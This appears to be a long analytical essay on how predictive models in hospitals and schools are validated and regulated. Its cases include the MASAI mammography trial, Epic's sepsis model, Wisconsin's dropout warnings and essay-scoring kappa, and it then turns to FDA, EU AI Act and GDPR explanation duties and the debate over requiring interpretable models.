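A grader's accuracy may still be what a school needs to know when it decides whether to use the grader at all. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it relieves pain, even though researchers still debate exactly how. By the same reasoning, a hospital or school could use a model that nobody can explain, provided good tests show that it works and later checks show that it still does.

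### From old records to live use

The steps below broadly follow *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a paper on models that help doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs.

1. Validate the finished model externally, on people and places new to it.
2. Check its calibration, meaning whether its predicted risks come true. Of the patients given a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20% should develop it. AUC can't show this, because halving every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged.
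3. Repeat both checks for subgroups, such as older patients. A model that catches 50% of cancers in a group with 5% of the cases, and 90% in everyone else, still catches 88% overall.
4. Run the model silently, on live cases but with its outputs hidden from staff. An NHS service did this with chest X-ray software, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), and reviewed the outputs afterwards.
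5. Run a randomised trial, in which some patients get care with the model and others get care without it. The result depends on how staff use the model as well as on its accuracy.
6. Monitor for drift, a loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or medical practice change.
7. Refer uncertain cases to a person.

Practice lags behind this list. Silent trials can reveal technical failures and falling accuracy, but *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) points out that they can't directly show whether a model saves staff time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review, reports that there is no formal guidance for silent trials and little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire their models. Agyei (2026) argues in *Beyond the algorithm* that it is often unclear who is responsible for this work.

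### Referring uncertain cases

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 70 wrong. It also gives a confidence value for each scan, and most of its errors are among the scans with low confidence. The hospital can send those to a radiologist and accept the model's answers for the rest.

| Scans referred | Scans accepted | Errors among accepted scans | Error rate among accepted scans |
|---|---|---|---|
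| 0 | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% |
| 50 | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 200 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |

The falling error rate on the scans the model keeps doesn't guarantee fewer errors overall, because radiologists still have to read the referred scans, which are probably the hardest. The model would have got 50 of the first 200 referred scans wrong, or 25%. If radiologists get 15% of them wrong, the total number of errors falls from 70 to 50. If they get 30% wrong, it rises to 80.

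Referral also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. A network that relies on a shortcut can be wrong with high confidence, so its errors stay among the accepted cases. In the Hanoi X-ray test, many false alarms remained even among the higher-confidence flags.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could reduce this work without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious findings on the images. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet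 study shows*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 just met that test. But the confidence interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% overstates the result.

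Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and that there were 82 interval cancers (those found between screening rounds) with AI and 93 without. These counts and the detection rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers may have been found earlier than they otherwise would have been, which could help those women, and some may have been too slow-growing ever to cause harm, but a two-year follow-up can't distinguish between these cases.

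This is still far stronger evidence than exists for any explanation method in medical imaging. The trial tested the software, triage rule and radiologists together in ordinary screening, and no one had to examine how the model works. But it can't show what the software responds to in an image, or whether that would still work with different equipment in another country. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the result is also no evidence for using the software alone.

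### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a hospital software vendor, when University of Michigan researchers published an external validation of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63 and was poorly calibrated. It raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

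Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians recognised sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

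The validation exposed the failure without access to the formula, but only after the model had spread. Access to the formula would have helped here. This version was a penalised logistic regression, so it was opaque because it was secret, not because it was complex. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version used antibiotics as a predictor. Whoever orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a doctor who saw them on a list of inputs could have objected at once, as with the priest's visit. The list wouldn't have shown how badly the model performed, though.

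Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many decision trees and can be adjusted to each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently alongside it. The more complex model did better at every site, although Epic had also dealt with some of the problems in the original design.

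Performance still varied a lot between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. The study wasn't designed to show whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

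A model's accuracy is harder to measure once the model is in use. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so look correct even if the patient doesn't have sepsis. A correct alert can also look like a false alarm if it leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is some reassurance about the first problem.

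### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a score estimating each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the scores of roughly 215,000 students and found an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% in the high-risk category.

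Calibration was worse. The scores understated students' chances of graduating, and by different amounts for different groups, which the overall AUC doesn't reveal. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white students scored around 0.35 and non-white students closer to 0.60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached white students before non-white students with the same real risk.

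The state gave the high-risk label to students below a fixed cut-off. To estimate whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared the graduation rates of students just below and just above it. The warnings were not randomly assigned, but these students were nearly alike except for the label. The label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). A gain of that size would be valuable, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

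Randomised trials of similar systems have been discouraging. In one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly within a year, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

A better explanation of the scores might not have changed much, because a counsellor with no tutoring to offer gains little from knowing which students are at risk or why. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never prescribed how schools should act on the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did. Perdomo and colleagues argue that information about schools and districts alone would have directed help just as well, since five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

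### How essay scorers pass their tests

Test developers validate an essay scorer mainly by measuring its agreement with human markers. The standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that a person scored i and the machine scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the machine gave out the same mix of scores at random. The weight is the squared gap between the scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

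Suppose a person and a machine each score the same 100 essays from 1 to 3, and each gives 25 ones, 50 twos and 25 threes. Random scoring would produce a total penalty of 100. If the machine is one point off on 20 essays, its penalty is 20 and kappa is 0.80. If it is two points off on only 10, the penalty is 40 and kappa is 0.60.

*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) warns that kappa also depends on the mix of scores. If the machine and the person each score 100 essays and give 5 ones, 90 twos and 5 threes, random scoring with that mix produces a penalty of only 20. Kappa is then 0 if their scores differ by one point on 20 essays, even though they agree on the other 80.

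*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found agreement (kappa) ranging from 0.00 to 0.97, so a good result on one test does little to predict the result on another.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools 890 results for short answers, says that kappa "effectively acts as a measure of accuracy". That is true only to the extent that the human marks are right. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each mark as a true score plus an error. If markers' errors are independent, they partly cancel out when two marks are averaged, and a machine trained on many such averages can come closer to the true score than one marker does. On a widely used set of essays, the average kappa between two human markers was 0.754. Uto calculates that a perfect scorer would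 reach about 0.926 against their combined marks, and one recent model reached 0.817.

Errors that markers share don't cancel out. If both markers take a point off 10 of the 100 essays for dialect phrases, which shouldn't count under the rubric, a machine that has learned to do the same gets a kappa of 1. A machine that follows the rubric disagrees with them on 10 essays and gets 0.90, so the unfair machine does better on the test. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) notes this danger but goes too far in treating a kappa of 0.81 as a sign of "very high bias", because a high kappa is equally compatible with fair marks. A testing agency could check for this bias by adding or removing dialect phrases in a sample of essays and seeing whether the scores change.

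Kappa is also an average, so it can miss a rare fault. The fault in Massachusetts affected fewer than one essay in 500, too few to change kappa much.

### Asthma, a new exam and a single patient

A model that predicts a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma could pass most of the steps listed earlier. At any hospital that treats asthmatic patients intensively, its predictions would be accurate and well calibrated, including for those patients. Running the model silently, without showing doctors its predictions, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because care would not have changed. The error would appear only once doctors used the model to send asthmatic patients home. A trial might then detect it through their deaths, whereas the additive model's curves show it beforehand.

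Rare subgroups are hard to test even in large trials. MASAI had 175 interval cancers among nearly 106,000 women, so a group making up 2% of participants would have had three or four. If a model catches 8 of 10 cases in a small group, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Researchers also have to think of a group before they can check it.

Conditions also change, and in schools it can take years to find out how that affected a model's accuracy. A hospital learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but Wisconsin had to wait more than four years to learn whether an eighth-grader graduated on time. It therefore trained its 2020–21 model on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. When the pandemic cancelled the 2020 exams, the state used scores from the year before, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash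 for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. Nobody could have known at the time how accurate the predictions would be.

Testing a model, however well, doesn't explain its result for a particular person. The department explains that a score of 60 means that 60% of similar students in earlier years graduated on time. A student who missed 25 days because of an operation might reply that those students aren't similar at all. To settle that, someone has to know whether the absences lowered the score and be able to discount them, and the model's overall accuracy helps with neither. Likewise, a patient who asks why the software flagged her mammogram can't get the answer from its accuracy rate.

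## What does the law require to be explained?

In the United States and the European Union, the patient with the flagged mammogram probably has no legal right to an explanation of why the model flagged it. None of the rules below bans black-box models. Some require a developer to describe a model in general terms to the hospital or doctor using it, and others require whoever made a decision to account for it to the person affected.

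| Rule | Who owes an account to whom | Model or single decision | Can a black box comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device regulation | Developer to health professional | Both | Possibly, if doctors can still check its advice |
| US "model cards", ending December 28, 2026 | Developer of records software to its users | Model | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Developer to hospital or school | Mostly the model | Probably |
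| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital or school to the person affected | Single decision | Unsettled |
| EU data protection law | Whoever makes an automated decision to the person affected | Single decision | Yes, with a truthful and readable account |
| US due process, as in the Houston case | Public employer to employee | Single decision | Not if its calculation is secret and uncheckable |

### Software that a doctor can check

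In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on January 29, explains how it reads them:

1. The software doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
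2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and is not meant to replace that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Only the fourth condition concerns explanation, and much of medical deep learning fails an earlier one. Software that analyses mammograms fails the first condition, however good its explanations are. So does the Hypotension Prediction Index, which analyses the arterial pressure wave.

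Software that fails a condition can still be sold, but it counts as a device and may need FDA clearance or approval first. A developer whose software uses only patient records can therefore either let doctors check the basis of its advice or accept regulation as a device.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the inputs and describing, in plain language, how they built and validated the software and what data they used. The doctor should also see relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary.

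In one of FDA's examples, software uses the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options. It passes FDA's test because the doctor can see both inputs, a summary of the analysis, a comparison with similar patients and a warning about days with no step data.

The other example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written report instead of the image. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the label summarises its performance. It still fails, because the doctor can't tell which information it considered, whether the training cases resemble the doctor's own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

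FDA's guidance doesn't rule out a deep network passing if SHAP supplies those variables, and developers may use other approaches that enable independent review. But a doctor given a list of influential variables may still be unable to predict how the model would respond if one of them changed. FDA's recommendations also don't include a test of whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model works. If a network's output cites a guideline and the relevant laboratory results, a doctor might have enough information to judge its advice, even if nobody can follow how the network produced it. The law firm Covington notes that FDA hasn't directly addressed how AI products can meet the conditions.

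### When there is no time to check

The FDA doesn't accept that a doctor can independently review advice in an urgent situation. In its guidance, the agency argues that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, gets worse when a doctor has no time to consider other information.

FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided it meets the other conditions. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, FDA treats it as a device. An alarm for sepsis is also a device, even if it uses only ordinary medical information. Using an interpretable model would not change these classifications, because a short formula can set off an alarm as urgent as one from a deep network.

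Until January 2026, FDA counted urgency against software under the third condition. It now does so under the fourth, but Covington points out that the agency's overall approach hasn't changed and that FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The guidance is non-binding, so a developer could argue that the statute allows more than the guidance does.

All of this concerns what a developer provides to a professional. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption, and the exemption gives patients no right to an explanation.

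### The end of the American model card

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covered predictive tools in electronic health records. From January 2025, developers of certified records software had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, in a disclosure known as a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these facts included who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it.

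A black box could easily meet this requirement, because the card described the model in general and didn't have to explain any patient's score. The card could still be useful. For example, a hospital that read how Epic had defined sepsis when validating its first model might have asked why the definition depended on billing codes.

In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to remove the model-card requirements completely. ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), lists 34 of the programme's 60 criteria for removal and seven for revision, including the one that contains the model-card requirements.

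ONC published the final HTI-5 rule on October 28, 2026, and GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives December 28 as its main effective date. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC retreated from much of its proposal and removed only 14 criteria. The final rule still removes the model card, however. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that developers of certified software also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools.

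ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments on the subject opposed the change. Some commenters argued that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. That is a good answer to ONC's first reason, because a doctor doesn't need to read a validation report during care if a hospital committee has already read it.

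Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, although a small hospital may have little bargaining power. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. That will be harder if a vendor won't disclose the inputs.

Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record how often staff overrule a tool, and cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to authorise treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the total to 84%, which means they approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This shows how much the outcome depended on human review, but it doesn't prove that the AI was wrong about those requests, since it may have been right to refer uncertain cases to a person.

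### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main transparency duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and they mostly require the company that develops a system to inform the organisation that uses it. The Act does not require every clinical system to explain its reasoning, although people sometimes claim that it does.

The Act treats medical software as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to include the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices. Annex III separately lists certain high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients.

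The education uses in Annex III include deciding who gets into a school or university, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education a student should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Automated essay scorers are likely to be covered, as is tutoring software that estimates a student's mastery to choose the next task. AI-text detectors are a harder case, because a university that uses one on a take-home essay, as in Orion Newby's case, might argue that no test was taking place.

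Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is the organisation using the system, such as a hospital or school. The developer must provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". That qualification suggests that the Act does not require every output to be explained. A deep network that gives well-calibrated risk estimates and comes with clear instructions could probably comply.

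Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and remain aware of automation bias. It mentions interpretation tools but doesn't require a model whose every step a person can follow. A warning about over-reliance may have little effect, since even explanations didn't protect clinicians from the biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

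Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives rights to the person affected. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

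A student rejected by a university based on an AI ranking could use this right. The woman with the flagged mammogram probably couldn't, since imaging software normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is an Annex III use. A patient put at the back of the queue by an emergency triage system would have a better claim.

It is unclear how much the university would have to tell the student. It could explain that the system ranked applicants, that staff reviewed the ranking, and that the student's low exam marks decided the outcome. If "main elements" means the university's reasons for its decision, that might be enough, even if nobody can explain the ranking itself. But if staff simply accepted the ranking, the university's reasons would be the ones behind the ranking, and a black box would make those much harder to explain.

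### Later dates for high-risk systems

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed both dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, including education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review confirms that medical devices are in the later group.

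Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Articles 13 and 14, so people may disagree about when it starts to apply. In practice, a claim under it would be difficult before the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

EU lawmakers also considered moving medical devices to a part of the Act where its requirements would have reached developers only through device law, but decided against it. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess medical devices, says the Act's requirements therefore still apply directly. It also warns that the extra year may not be enough to authorise those bodies to assess AI.

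### Explaining an automated decision in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that the customer wasn't creditworthy enough. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data.

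Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation. The complete list of multiplications that produced the mammogram's 0.87 would fail, even though it is accurate. The court suggested that a company could meet the requirement by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce for a black box by rerunning it with altered inputs.

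The words "actually applied" are also a reason not to accept an explanation just because it is plausible. If a dropout model ignores how often students log in, a college shouldn't tell a student that few logins contributed to the score, even if one version of SHAP attributes part of the score to them. A language model's reasons for a grade would need similar checking, however fluent they are.

A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see.

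The main limit on this right is that it covers only solely automated decisions, which excludes a case where a radiologist examines the mammogram and decides whether to call the woman back. If an engine alone marks an entrance exam, the decision may well be covered, and European regulators have given university admissions as an example of a decision with a significant effect. Cases with a nominal human decision-maker are harder. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a teacher who nearly always accepts a machine's mark, but the case was about credit.

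The law could still change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR are under negotiation.

### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

The best-known American court case on unexplained scores in schools concerned a statistical formula for rating teachers. Houston's school district used EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results, and the district could dismiss teachers with low scores. The vendor, SAS, treated its software as a trade secret. An expert working for the teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information provided.

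In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial because bad data or faulty code could make their scores wrong, and they had no meaningful way to find out. The judge rejected their other constitutional claims and didn't order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, reasoning that if secret scores were incompatible with due process, the remedy was for the district to stop using them for employment decisions. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

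The Houston teachers needed enough information to check the calculation, while the Austrian customer needed an account that an ordinary person could understand. Publishing a deep network's weights and a teacher's data might meet the teachers' need, because an expert could rerun the network, but it wouldn't help the customer. A counterfactual might satisfy the customer but wouldn't let an expert check for faulty code.

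The ruling has limited reach because it came from a trial court, the case ended in a settlement, and the decision depended on public employees' constitutional interest in their jobs. A student contesting one essay mark would have a weaker claim, and a private university doesn't have the same constitutional duty. Newby's victory over Adelphi was based on the university's evidence and procedure, not on a right to know how the detector works.

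### A second marker instead of a reason

A school can also give students a remedy without explaining the model. In Texas, *H.B. No. 4390* (Davis, 2025) proposed that the state notify parents in writing whenever a machine scores a student's written answers. If the student didn't perform satisfactorily on the test, a parent could request free rescoring without machine grading. The bill gives parents no rights unless it is enacted, and the existing option in Texas has been a $50 rescore.

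A black box could satisfy both parts of the proposal. A family would learn from the notice that a machine was involved but not why it gave a zero, and the second marker doesn't need to know why. For a student who needs a corrected mark more than a reason, a second marking may be the better remedy. Removing the fee would also help families who can't risk $50. But a student who passed with an unfairly low mark would get nothing, and students wouldn't learn how to write a better essay from a new mark without comments.

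## Should interpretable models be required in high-stakes settings?

Re-marking can correct one student's score, but the model that produced it stays in use. Some researchers would rather restrict the models themselves. Rudin's proposal, the best known, would take some black-box models off the market even if they worked well.

### What Rudin's rule says

Rudin proposes a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" if an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies could then sell a black box only for tasks where no transparent model does as well. Selling one for any other task might count as false advertising.

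Rudin's rule is milder than the title of her paper, which calls for people to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Under the rule, a hospital could keep a deep network that outperforms every interpretable alternative. Mirai, which predicts breast cancer better than the simpler AsymMirai, would stay legal on that evidence. The rule would bar an ordinary network for grading knee arthritis, because a bottleneck model grades it at least as well. Rudin warns that applying the rule too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) is stricter. It rejects black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and suggests that they probably never are.

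The rule also covers secret models, because Rudin counts a model as a black box if its owner hides it. She thinks COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, would be interpretable if its owner published it. The same is probably true of Epic's first sepsis model, a logistic regression.

Her case for the rule rests on three premises: a post hoc explanation can't be wholly faithful, people can usually find an equally accurate interpretable model, and people must be able to find a model's errors when the stakes are high. Critics have challenged all three.

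### Can a simplification be a good explanation?

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything a model computes, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group a patient is in.

Even a model that perfectly imitates a black box's outputs may not explain them, because it can reach the same outputs from different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

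Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. They discuss the reply that scientists often explain things with simplified models. The ideal gas law ignores almost everything about individual molecules, yet it explains why a sealed can bursts in a fire. Blackman and Veerapen agree, and add that all of medical science simplifies. An incomplete explanation can also be true. For example, "With the assignments handed in, the predicted risk would be 0.20" leaves out most of the dropout model but is exactly right about that one output.

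Engineers know when the gas law fails, though, such as at very high pressure, while doctors have no similar guide to when a heat map fails. Rudin's premise is therefore too strong as she states it, but a weaker version holds: a doctor usually can't tell whether the explanation for a particular patient is misleading.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that how much this matters depends partly on the data. A highlighted patch on a scan could mean many things. If an explanation method singles out a patient's weight and blood glucose, a doctor can at least judge whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction, though the model may not have used them.

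Someone can accept this premise and still reject Rudin's rule. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) are as critical of post hoc explanations as she is. They say that such explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. A tiny change to an image can produce a very different explanation, and if a device combines several black boxes, an investigator has to piece together a partial explanation of each. Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask for clinical trials instead of explanations. By then, most AI devices had reached the US market by showing only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a trial.

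Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also recommend thorough internal and external validation and caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use. Rudin and these critics agree that doctors shouldn't base a decision about one patient on a post hoc explanation, but they disagree about what should replace it.

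Babic and colleagues also see a drawback in requiring explanations. If regulators approved only black boxes that a simple model can imitate well, developers would have to avoid the most complex models even where those are the most accurate. They suggest instead letting people change the inputs and see how the output changes. For example, a doctor and the parents of an extremely premature baby can use a decision aid together to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation.

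### Is there usually an interpretable model that does as well?

Interpretable models are often as accurate as black-box models on patient records, while results on images are more mixed. Blackman and Veerapen argue on mathematical grounds that, in general, requiring explainability can reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged, but never improve it. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall.

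That is true of the best possible models, but developers only have the model that scored highest on a limited set of data, and it may have done so by learning that data's peculiarities. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites a review of medical imaging which found that efforts to raise benchmark scores can bring diminishing returns. A constraint can help in such conditions. When Koh and colleagues switched the backgrounds in their bird photographs, the bottleneck models did better than the ordinary network.

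*From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* (Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues, 2025), by doctors in Genoa who treat severe infections, describes a case in which a complex model brought little benefit. A deep network was used to distinguish fungal from bacterial bloodstream infections in more than 12,000 cases. It detected 70% of the fungal infections and correctly ruled out fungal infection in 58% of the other cases, about as well as older models built on known risk factors. Giacobbe and colleagues suspect that the data limited its performance. Large data sets consist mostly of billing codes and routine blood tests, while a small study can record details that matter, such as whether the patient has a catheter.

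Like Rudin, the doctors conclude that a hospital should prefer the simpler model when the two are equally accurate. But the network had relied on blood platelets, creatinine and other measurements from which no clinician could predict a fungal infection unaided. If later networks get much more out of such data, the doctors think medicine may have to accept some predictions that nobody can meaningfully explain. They also cite a study in which complex models predicted resistance to four antibiotics better than logistic regression did.

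Grote disagrees with Rudin less than the paper's title suggests. Grote doubts that logistic regression or a decision tree can replace a deep network that performs extremely well on a clinical task, but defends hybrids, which combine a deep network with parts that people can follow. One hybrid is the prototype network for breast masses. Another, BagNets, scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores, and it performed nearly as well as the best deep networks on a standard collection of photographs.

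Grote would prefer a model that works in a known and stable way to one that performs brilliantly in some conditions and fails badly in others. This preference is reasonable if hybrids are more stable, but Grote concedes that researchers still have to show that hybrids reduce doctors' errors or give developers better control. The evidence that simpler models, including hybrids, bring benefits is still weaker than their appeal suggests.

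### Do people have to be able to find the errors?

Rudin gives several reasons for her last premise. The company that sells a model loses little when one prediction is wrong, so it has a weak incentive to look for faults. People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. And people often have relevant information that a model doesn't use. The COMPAS score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, but a judge who can't see the formula may assume that it does.

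A seizure can briefly raise a patient's blood lactate. A doctor who knows about the seizure can discount the points that an additive model gives for lactate, but can't easily remove lactate's effect from a deep network's risk score.

People can read a model and still miss its faults. Grote cites research in which people struggled to detect glitches even in quite simple interpretable models, because they had too much information to take in. Rudin is too confident in saying that the pneumonia network's hospital shortcut would never have gone unnoticed in an interpretable model, because a finding's score in a bottleneck model can leak the same information about the hospital.

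### Lithium and the comparison with drugs

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London questioned whether anyone needs to understand how a model works internally. Blackman and Veerapen describe him as the most cited author on that side of the debate. Medicine knows so little about the causes of disease that many treatments, including lithium and paracetamol, rest on trials rather than on a full explanation of how they work.

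Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory implied that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from coming back, until trials showed that the theory was false. Preferring a less accurate model because it is easier to understand could likewise put patients at risk.

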